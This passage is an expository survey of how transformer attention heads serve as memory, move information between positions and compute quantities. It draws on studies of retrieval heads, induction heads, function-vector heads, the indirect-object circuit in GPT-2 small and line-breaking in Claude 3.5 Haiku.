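In the second formula, if all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly that key's value, because every other dot product is zero. But 64 dimensions have room for only 64 such keys. In a longer text the keys overlap, so the query returns the correct value mixed with parts of many others. Keys overlap in ordinary attention too, but there each entry remains separate and the softmax can reduce the weight of a poor match to almost nothing. Newer linear designs limit the interference by fading or correcting old entries, but some information is permanently lost.

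Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, compared a transformer with several recurrent models on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model must retrieve a short piece of information, the needle, from a long irrelevant text. The table gives the results for the hardest kind of needle, a long random identifier. Deep linear attention and Titans are recurrent designs whose memory is itself a small neural network, which the model updates as it reads. For the rows marked "with growing memory", Behrouz and colleagues changed these designs so that the model saves a copy of its memory after each segment of the text, and later tokens can read from all the copies.

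| Identifiers recalled (%) | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 78.0 | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| Deep linear attention | 18.2 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Deep linear attention with growing memory | 48.2 | 34.4 | 18.2 |
| Titans | 74.2 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Titans with growing memory | 89.4 | 69.0 | 32.2 |

Comparing a design with its extended version is more informative than comparing it with the transformer, because the two versions differ less. On six tests of recall from documents, Titans averaged 31.8 without the addition and 40.5 with it, close to the transformer's 41.0.

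However, the growing memory helped Titans little without a good way to choose among the saved copies. The extended models weight each copy by how well the contents of its segment match the current token. When Behrouz and colleagues made the weights depend only on the current token, the Titans average fell to 33.0, even though the model still had all the copies.

A fixed-size memory can also be enough. On the easiest needle test, where a model must retrieve a passkey, Titans scored 100% at every length and the transformer scored between 76% and 89%. Titans also predicted ordinary text better than the transformer. At the larger of two model sizes, its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 15.6, against 17.9 for an improved transformer. So exact attention seems to matter most when a model has to reproduce arbitrary details from a long text, and much less for predicting the next word in general.

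Deleting part of an ordinary transformer's cache is another way to test the memory view. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues removed from 10% to 90% of the entries in five Llama and Qwen models, then asked questions about passages they had constructed. The models still answered well after moderate cuts. On simple invented biographies, two of them kept scores above 90 out of 100 until about 40% of the entries were gone. At around 90%, the models suddenly began to make up far more answers. This jump coincided with a rise in the share of answer-relevant tokens whose entries had been deleted from every head. The passages had at most about 1,300 words, so the threshold could well be different for long documents.

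Some failures occurred even though the relevant entries had survived. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute these to heads that concentrate on the same few tokens and do not shift to the remaining evidence when those tokens disappear. They conclude that keeping an entry does not guarantee that the model can use it. The drop to 33.0 in the Titans experiment supports the same conclusion from the opposite direction.

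### Retrieval heads

These experiments treat attention as a whole. The best evidence that particular heads let a model recall earlier words comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They gave needle tests to models from four families, Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5. One needle was the statement that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco.

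Wu and colleagues then looked at what each head attended to while the model wrote its answer. They counted a head as copying a token if it gave its largest attention weight to that token in the needle when the model produced the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at different depths.

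Between 45% and 73% of the heads scored zero. Only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Of the 1,024 heads in a version of Llama 2 7B, 12 were active in every test, and weaker ones responded only to certain needles or parts of them. Models derived from the same base model had largely the same retrieval heads, even after further training on long texts or as chatbots. Retrieval heads therefore seem to form in the original training.

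A high score shows only that a head attends to the right token at the right time. To test whether models depended on these heads, Wu and colleagues disabled them. With the top 50 disabled, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, whereas disabling 50 random heads did much less harm. As more heads were disabled, the models went from recalling only part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park, to inventing fluent but wrong answers.

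Disabling retrieval heads affected more than needle tests. It lowered a Mistral model's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps. The loss was small when the model answered the same kinds of questions without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers still use this score to detect retrieval heads, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026). The score counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that helps the model paraphrase an earlier sentence or keep track of its subject could score zero. The low percentages are therefore for heads that copy verbatim, not for all heads that use earlier words.

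### Keeping exact attention in only some heads

If so few heads recall earlier words exactly, the others might not need a full record of the text. Many recent models already mix full attention with more efficient kinds, usually by assigning one kind to each layer. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns them by head instead, so it is a fairly direct test of the idea behind retrieval heads.

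They started from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in all. To find the important heads, they prepared pairs of needle tests that differed only in the hidden answer. While the model processed one text, they replaced a single head's output with its output from the other text and measured how far this moved the model from the right answer towards the wrong one. They did not rely on attention weights to select heads, because a head can give a token a large weight and still have little effect on the answer. They also traced which earlier heads fed information to the heads they had found.

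By this measure, 29 heads (6.5%) were critical for retrieval, and 407 had almost no effect. Disabling the top few, about 1% of all heads, made most needle answers wrong. The exact share of critical heads depends on the cutoff, as it does for Wu and colleagues, but two different methods applied to models of different generations both gave a figure of a few percent.

Tan and colleagues then kept full attention in 112 heads and converted the other 336 to a form of linear attention, with some further training to let the model adjust. They ranked the heads by importance for retrieval and for general ability, and compared this choice with several others:

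| How the 112 heads were chosen | One needle, 16K–32K tokens | One needle, 64K–256K tokens | Easy reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked in the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Random, from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 62.4 |
| Highest-ranked four in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| Random four in each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 63.0 |

The first two rows suggest that it matters a great deal which heads keep exact access to the text. But choosing heads at random from the whole model can leave some layers with no full attention, which may itself hurt performance. When every layer kept four heads, choosing the best ones helped only a little with shorter texts and not at all with longer ones. Much of the advantage in the first row therefore seems to come from being able to give some layers more full-attention heads than others. Further training may also have allowed heads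 to take on functions they did not have before.

The last column hardly changes, which agrees with the results for Titans. A model can lose most of its exact access to the text and still do about as well on tests with short questions. On harder reasoning tests, though, the choice of heads changed scores by several points.

### Where the memory is

There is good evidence that attention gives a model access to details of earlier text, and that a small set of heads does much of the verbatim recall. It is less clear that the memory itself is in the heads.

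A head's weights stay fixed after training, so they store nothing about the present text. The model stores keys and values instead. The head influences what is stored, because its weights reduce the 768-entry vector at each position to a 64-number key and a 64-number value. If those numbers don't encode which surname appeared there, that head cannot recover it later.

The model doesn't strictly need the cache either. Software could discard it after every token and recompute all the keys and values from the text, and the output would be the same apart from rounding errors. Only the list of tokens has to be kept from one step to the next. At two bytes per token, a text of 1,024 tokens takes up about two kilobytes, while its cache in GPT-2 small holds 18.9 million numbers. One could fairly call the stored text the memory and the cache a way to avoid repeating computation.

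This is a good objection to treating the cache as the memory, but it doesn't affect the comparison with recurrent models. With or without a cache, a transformer makes each prediction using a separate key and value for every earlier position, whereas a recurrent model has only its compressed state. Deleting cache entries changes the output if the model has to predict without those keys and values, but not if it recomputes them.

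After the first layers, each stored vector also holds information about more than a single word. By the middle of GPT-2 small, the vector at "Smith" includes what earlier heads have moved there and what neurons have added. It may indicate that Smith is a doctor, or that "Smith" is the subject of the sentence. The stored vectors in Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 model were similar, since each summarised the whole sentence with an emphasis on the words around one position. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, depend on this mixing.

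As a result, a head that attends to "Smith" is not necessarily retrieving the word "Smith", and information about the word may be elsewhere. This could partly explain why models still work after losing so many cache entries. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues argue that a model must fail once every head has lost the relevant tokens, but this assumes that nothing has already copied the answer to another position.

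"Memory" is therefore a reasonable name for the keys and values together. A head is closer to a mechanism for reading that memory, with its own way of indexing the entries and its own rule for what to take from them.

### Why one reader is not enough

A model has a fixed number of heads, however many words it remembers. GPT-2 small has 144, whether the text has eight tokens or 1,024, and all of them run at every position. In a longer text, each head has more keys and values to draw on. One head can attend to several words at once, and several heads can attend to the same word, so there is no one-to-one match between heads and remembered words.

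However, a head that attends to several words returns a single blend of their values, whereas a database search returns each matching record separately. In "Doctor Smith Jones Doctor", the head blends the values for "Smith" and "Jones". Later parts of the model may be able to detect both names in the blend if the two values point in different directions, but they cannot recover the order of the names unless the values also carry some information about it.

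Vaswani and colleagues gave such blending as their reason for using several heads. Adler (2025) gives another reason in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, and it applies even if each query needs only one word.

Adler considers a set of items that each have one partner. Given any selection of these items, a layer of heads has to match each one with its partner if the partner is also in the selection. Adler asks how many such pairs the layer can handle with a fixed budget, which is the number of heads times the number of entries in each key. For a layer of GPT-2 small, the budget is 12 × 64 = 768.

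A head can mix up its stored pairs because there are usually many more items than entries in the vectors that represent them. GPT-2 small represents 50,257 tokens with vectors of 768 entries, so the vectors must overlap. A head stores its pairs as a sum in one matrix, W_QK. When the head computes scores to match "Doctor" with its partner, every word whose vector overlaps with that of "Doctor" also contributes a little. With thousands of pairs stored, these contributions can add up to more than the correct match.

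Suppose the designer divides the budget among ten smaller heads, each responsible for a tenth of the pairs. Each head has less room, but far fewer pairs interfere with each other. Adler proves that the reduction in noise can outweigh the loss of room, so the layer as a whole can handle more pairs. The best number of heads is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of entries in their vectors.

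The argument requires some competition between possible matches. If the ten heads just added up their raw scores, they would be equivalent to one large head, with the same noise. In Adler's main model, the head with the highest score determines the result, which is simpler than a real transformer. But experiments showed the same benefit with ordinary softmax and in a complete one-layer transformer that used GPT-2's token vectors. These were small models on artificial tasks, so it remains uncertain how much of the benefit of having many heads in a large language model comes from this effect.

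## The view that heads move information between positions

A head reads from earlier text and writes what it has read to another position. Elhage and colleagues built their December 2021 account around this, describing a head's basic act as reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another.

A head that copies "Smith" from position 2 to position 8 fits both the information-movement view and the memory view. On the information-movement view, though, a head can also move information other than a word. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. A head can also move information to a position other than the one where the model uses it to predict a word. For example, a head in an early layer can bring information from position 1 to position 2,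 and a head in a later layer can pick it up there.

Luger and colleagues found an odd case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from the word "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote features related to Zambia at "a". A later head then read those features from "a", which is hard to describe as remembering the word "a", or even "chikumbuso".

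### One layer of heads

To find out what such movement can achieve, Elhage and colleagues trained models with no neurons and only one or two layers of heads. In a one-layer model, a token can influence a prediction by only two routes. The present token's vector goes straight to the output, and each head brings something from the tokens it attends to. The score of a possible next token C at position i is therefore

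score(C) = D(C, token i) + the sum over heads and positions j of weight(i, j) × O(C, token j)

D and O are tables with one entry for each pair of tokens. If W_E turns a token into its starting vector and W_U turns a finished vector into scores, then D = W_U W_E, and each head has its own O = W_U W_OV W_E. Each head also has a table, from its QK circuit, of how strongly one token attends to another. (Position also affects the attention weights in these models, but not the other two tables.)

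D mostly records which tokens tend to follow which. A head's two tables together give patterns of the form "A … B, then C", in which C becomes more likely if A occurred earlier and B is the current token. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams. In one of their examples, "Israel … K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

Quanta Magazine explained this with the example "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". At the last token, "Doctor", the head's first table gives a high score to common surnames, so the head attends to "Smith". Its second table links "Smith" to itself, so the head raises the score of "Smith" as the next token. In the notation above, A and C are both "Smith" and B is "Doctor".

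By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, meaning that attending to a token tended to make that same token more likely in the output. Elhage and colleagues considered the measure imperfect, but it agreed with what they saw in the tables.

The head predicts "Smith" correctly without using the fact that "Smith" followed "Doctor" earlier. In "Nurse Smith met Doctor Jones because Doctor", the weights on "Smith" and "Jones" depend on their positions and on how strongly the model learned in training to associate each name with "Doctor". Nothing at "Jones" marks it as the name that came after "Doctor", so the head may well favour "Smith".

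A one-layer model is also hard to understand as a whole, because each head has two tables, each with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. They could look up any entry, but nobody could keep all of them in mind.

### Two layers of heads and the name "Gigamuru"

Quanta Magazine then replaced "Smith" with an invented name, "Gigamuru", treated here as a single token for simplicity. A one-layer model fails on this example because training never linked "Doctor" with "Gigamuru" or "Gigamuru" with itself. A two-layer model can succeed by using two heads in sequence.

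A head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the position just before. It copies the identity of that token into a part of the vector that the present token does not use, so each position now holds two pieces of information:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Doctor | Gigamuru | went | to | the | store | because | Doctor |
| Token before it, written by the first head | – | Doctor | Gigamuru | went | to | the | store | because |

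At position 8, a head in the second layer computes its query from the current token, "Doctor". It computes its keys from the bottom row of the table, so the query matches only the key at position 2. If that match scores 5 and the other seven positions score 0, position 2 gets about 95% of the attention weight.

The second head's OV circuit reads from the middle row. It takes "Gigamuru" from position 2 and raises its score as the next token.

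The first head is a previous-token head, and the second is an induction head. The induction head's rule is that if B followed A earlier, B is likely to follow when A appears again. This rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works for words the model has never seen together. In practice, an invented name would break into several tokens, and the same rule would reproduce it one token at a time.

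The two heads must be in different layers because heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output. According to Elhage and colleagues, a later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. The induction head uses it in its keys. If the output goes into the values instead, the two heads together act like one head that moves information in two hops, for example from the subject of the previous clause. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, this two-hop movement contributed very little.

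Elhage and colleagues tested their account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right places, and the learned weights had the form the account requires. They later found an error in the software behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but it showed that two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So the two-step version is the minimal one, and trained models can have more elaborate versions.

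### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means getting better at a task from the text of the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

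"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's score. The paper covers 34 models, from one-layer models without neurons to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and reports more than 50,000 tests that each removed a single head.

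In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. In the larger models this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before then, prediction error was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, while the one-layer model showed no abrupt improvement and formed no induction heads.

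The changes in individual predictions also fit what induction heads would do. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions, which would lead an induction head to predict "Dursley" again.

Two things happening together doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key from the position before:

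new key at j = a × k_j + (1 − a) × k_(j−1)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change does what a previous-token head would otherwise do, so a single layer should be enough for induction. With the change, one-layer models did show the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

Removing heads gave the most direct evidence. In small models without neurons, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing these heads from small models with neurons also reduced in-context learning, but the result was harder to interpret because in-context learning could depend on heads and neurons working together.

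For the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues had no such removals. They had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, which makes it less surprising that two changes seem to coincide. They also pointed to a possible common cause. Perhaps this is the moment when a model learns to use one head's output in another at all, and induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that then become possible. They rated their own evidence as follows:

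| Claim | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

To make the claim about large models more plausible, they showed that some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. These examples don't show how much of the model's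 in-context learning such heads account for.

### Which heads let a model learn from examples

In-context learning usually refers more specifically to a model performing a task after seeing a few examples of it. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo". An ordinary induction head doesn't help here, because neither "Egypt" nor "Cairo" has appeared earlier in the text.

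*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed another mechanism. When a model processes such a prompt, some heads write a vector that represents the task, such as giving a country's capital. Researchers can extract this function vector and add it to the model's residual stream on a different prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes an antonym vector that can make a model produce antonyms even when its prompt contains no examples of them. The heads that contribute most to function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples. So they too move information to the position where the model must answer, but they move a representation of the task rather than a word from the prompt.

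Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions. The induction score is the share of attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

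In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other models, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

This relation matters for experiments that remove heads, because removing the best induction heads may also remove some good function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the experiment twice, the second time leaving the top 2% of heads of the other kind in place. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by fixing their outputs at an average value, then tested the models on 19 tasks with 10 examples in each prompt.

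In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads reduced accuracy considerably, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

On Olsson and colleagues' measure, by contrast, removing induction heads reduced the advantage of the 500th token more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Much ordinary text repeats itself, and induction heads help a model predict the repetitions. Learning a task from examples is a different ability, but both are called in-context learning, which has caused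 much of the confusion.

Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion about examples. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, removing a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the models then gained little from examples. Yin and Steinhardt attribute results of this kind to heads that score highly on both measures. That could well explain the results on language tasks. It is less clear whether it explains the results on abstract patterns, since induction heads may be especially useful for them.

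Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. They lean towards the view that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the more useful function-vector mechanism develops. They also consider whether these heads carry out both mechanisms, with induction scores falling only because the heads' attention is divided. They doubt this because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a good deal.

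A model that never became good at induction would test the first guess. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to training one in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They left a token out of the training objective whenever the model could have predicted it by repeating an earlier pair of tokens, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The resulting billion-parameter model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely reduced this accuracy.

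Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of copying it. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. Some of the ordinary model's success came from repeating answers that happened to occur in the examples. When they removed such examples, the ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, while the altered model scored 22.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model, but without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues had observed.

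So models don't seem to need to form strong induction heads before they can learn from examples. But the altered model still had some weak ones, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a little induction is needed. The accuracies are also low for both models, and a billion parameters is small.

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start training with few layers and gain more by duplicating existing ones, and models that run the same block of layers several times. In the main comparison, at about 3 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt both types of model more than it hurt a standard model, both on tasks with examples and on predicting later tokens. One reason for the larger effect may be that duplicating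 layers also duplicates the induction heads that formed early. Function-vector heads remained important in all the models.

### Matching by sound

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models match similar things as well as identical ones. They could show this behaviour but not how the heads produced it. Luger and colleagues later examined the internal workings of one such head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

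In the poem used as input, one line ended in "dream" and a later line ended in "gleam". At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". This could not be ordinary induction, because "gleam" had not occurred before. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into pairs of features, one from each position. The leading pair matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound.

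The head matched by sound, but its OV circuit copied as an ordinary induction head's does. It read that the token at the attended position was a line break and made a line break more likely as the next token. Compared with the table for "Gigamuru", only the bottom row differs, because it holds the sound of the preceding token instead of its identity.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. These heads were more common in the middle layers, while heads in early layers more often matched exact tokens. The usual induction score counts only exact matches, so it misses these looser ones. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison therefore calls for some caution, because it would not have counted a head that matches only by meaning as an induction head.

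### A circuit of heads with different roles

Each of these cases depends mainly on one or two heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of these sentences.

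Their method works backwards from the prediction. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head passes to a chosen later part with what it would pass if the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrank, that connection mattered. Having found the heads that affect the prediction directly, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. This gave them 26 heads in seven classes, five of which form the main chain:

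| Class of head | Writes at | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Induction | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | That "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | The same |
| S-inhibition (S stands for the subject, "John") | The final "to" | The second "John" | Which name to avoid, and where it first occurred |
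| Name-mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | The name "Mary" |

Without the S-inhibition heads, the name-mover heads would attend to both names. The S-inhibition heads change the name-mover heads' queries so that "John" gets less attention, which leaves "Mary". Only this last step resembles recalling a word.

The earlier heads mostly pass along a position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences that gave a different position signal. This reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads did. Using a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. They compare the signal to a pointer, which gives the location of information instead of the information itself. Olsson and colleagues had seen evidence of something similar in GPT-2, where one head retrieves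 the position of a token's earlier occurrence and an induction head attends to the position after it.

The induction heads in this circuit pass the usual test on random tokens, but here the model unexpectedly uses their output to locate "John" rather than to predict the word that followed it. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

The other two classes are heads that take over when researchers disable the name-movers, and negative name-movers, which attend to a name and lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that these negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports a similar opposition in three Pythia models, where some of the heads that respond to the examples in a prompt make the correct answer less likely.

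To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues fixed all heads outside it at their average values. The gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" was still 87% of its normal size. But they left the neurons running, and the model could not do the task when they disabled all the MLP layers after the first. They also searched for and found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit very differently from the whole model, so the circuit is incomplete.

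If the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should confuse it, and this prediction was correct. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

### The objection that every head moves information

A head's output is by definition a weighted mix of vectors computed from the positions it attends to, so even an untrained head with random weights moves information between positions. The only exception is a head that attends only to its own position. The view that heads move information therefore describes their design and leaves open what any particular head does, whereas the memory view makes a claim about a given head that an experiment could show to be false.

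This is correct but not decisive, because the account also requires a description of a head to include where the head reads and writes, what it carries, and which later part of the model uses it. Wang and colleagues gave such descriptions for whole classes of heads, and their experiments could have shown those descriptions to be wrong. For example, if the S-inhibition heads had depended mainly on the name, changing the name would have had a larger effect than changing the position.

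On this account, induction takes two moves in sequence, so a one-layer model should not be able to learn it unless the architecture supplies one of the moves. Olsson and colleagues confirmed that one-layer models can learn induction with their altered keys but not without them.

Describing a head from one task may still mislead. Luger and colleagues report that what a head does across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. A narrow test can also miss a use, as a test on random tokens would not have revealed that the induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are used as pointers.

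"Moving" also describes the OV circuit better than the QK circuit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that when one head's output changes where another attends, the result is more than a longer chain of movement. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, neither occurrence of "John" alone contains the information that the name occurs twice. A head must compare the two positions to obtain it, so the heads that pass this information on also compute it.

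## The view that heads calculate as well as fetch

Some heads compute results that are much less explicit in the text than the repetition of a name. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example, from a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line.

### The line-breaking task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a new line starts when the next word doesn't fit. A person can see how much room is left, but a language model receives only tokens, without their character counts, and the text rarely includes the width.

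In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which with a space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model has to estimate the number of characters so far in the line, the line width, the difference between them, and the length of the next word.

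To test the model more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Counting the characters

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it averages what it reads and can't simply add up the lengths of the tokens in a line. But the weights can indicate how many tokens there are. If a head spreads its attention equally over the last newline and the nine tokens after it, the newline gets a weight of 0.1. With 19 tokens after it, the newline gets 0.05. Multiplying the number of tokens by their average length gives a rough character count.

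The heads in the model's first layer use a variant of this. Each one attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to roughly the previous four to eight. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output indicates a count of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters while it attends to the newline. If its reach is eight tokens, the line must have at least 12 tokens once the newline is out of reach, and the output then indicates about 48 characters. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

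Each head's estimate is crude, but the heads switch at different points in the line, so their sum is much more accurate. Gurnee and colleagues measured this accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the true counts that the estimates account for. Five first-layer heads together reached an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97, because the second-layer heads refine the first estimate.

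The model represents the count along a twisting curve, rather than as a single number that grows along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues found this curve by averaging the vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the 150 averages. Each first-layer head's output moves almost along a straight line as the count grows, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together.

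Two imaginary heads show how this can happen. Over the first 20 characters, the first head's output grows from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and then it stays there. The second head's output stays at (0, 0) for those 20 characters, then grows to (0, 1) over the next 20. The sum of the two outputs moves right to (1, 0), then turns and moves up to (1, 1), even though each head's output moves in a straight line.

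### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token holds an estimate of the length of the line it ends. The model computes this estimate much as it computes the running count, but with a partly different set of heads. At least one of these heads also does unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

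Boundary heads, which compare the count with the width, need the count to lie on a curve. If the model stored each quantity along a single direction, a head's score would grow with count × width, because the score multiplies something from one position by something from another. A count of 42 in a 50-character line would score 2,100, while a count of 60 in a 100-character line would score 6,000, even though that line has far more room left.

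On a curve, the head can rotate one quantity relative to the other. As a simplified example, put a count of i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a width of k at 2k degrees. If the head's query matrix turns the count by a further 10 degrees, which corresponds to five characters, the score is proportional to

cos(2 × (k − i − 5)°)

This is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. It is about 0.99 for 42 characters out of 50 and 0.34 for 60 out of 100.

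The real curves have more dimensions than a circle, but the boundary heads work this way. Their query and key matrices align each count with a slightly larger width, so the heads attend strongly to an earlier newline when the current line is almost full.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. One such head produces similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The model therefore uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. One head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. The sum of their outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the possible counts of remaining characters are evenly spaced. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others must exist.

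Later in the model, some features respond only when the likely next word is longer than the space left on the line. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions there, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Given one position where a newline came next and one where it did not, a classifier using such a boundary ranked the newline position higher 91% of the time.

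### Does the model use these quantities?

A model may not use a quantity in its predictions even if researchers can read it from the model's vectors, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the vectors to see whether the predictions changed. When they removed the directions that hold the character count from one early layer, the model became much worse at predicting newlines but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. The same happened when they removed the directions that hold the number of characters remaining. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" text with the average for other counts. This altered only the six dimensions of the curve, but it changed whether the model broke the line.

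These experiments show that the model uses the count and the characters remaining, but they don't disable the heads that compute them. Another experiment tested the heads themselves. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one would instead attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break, although it did not change the line's length.

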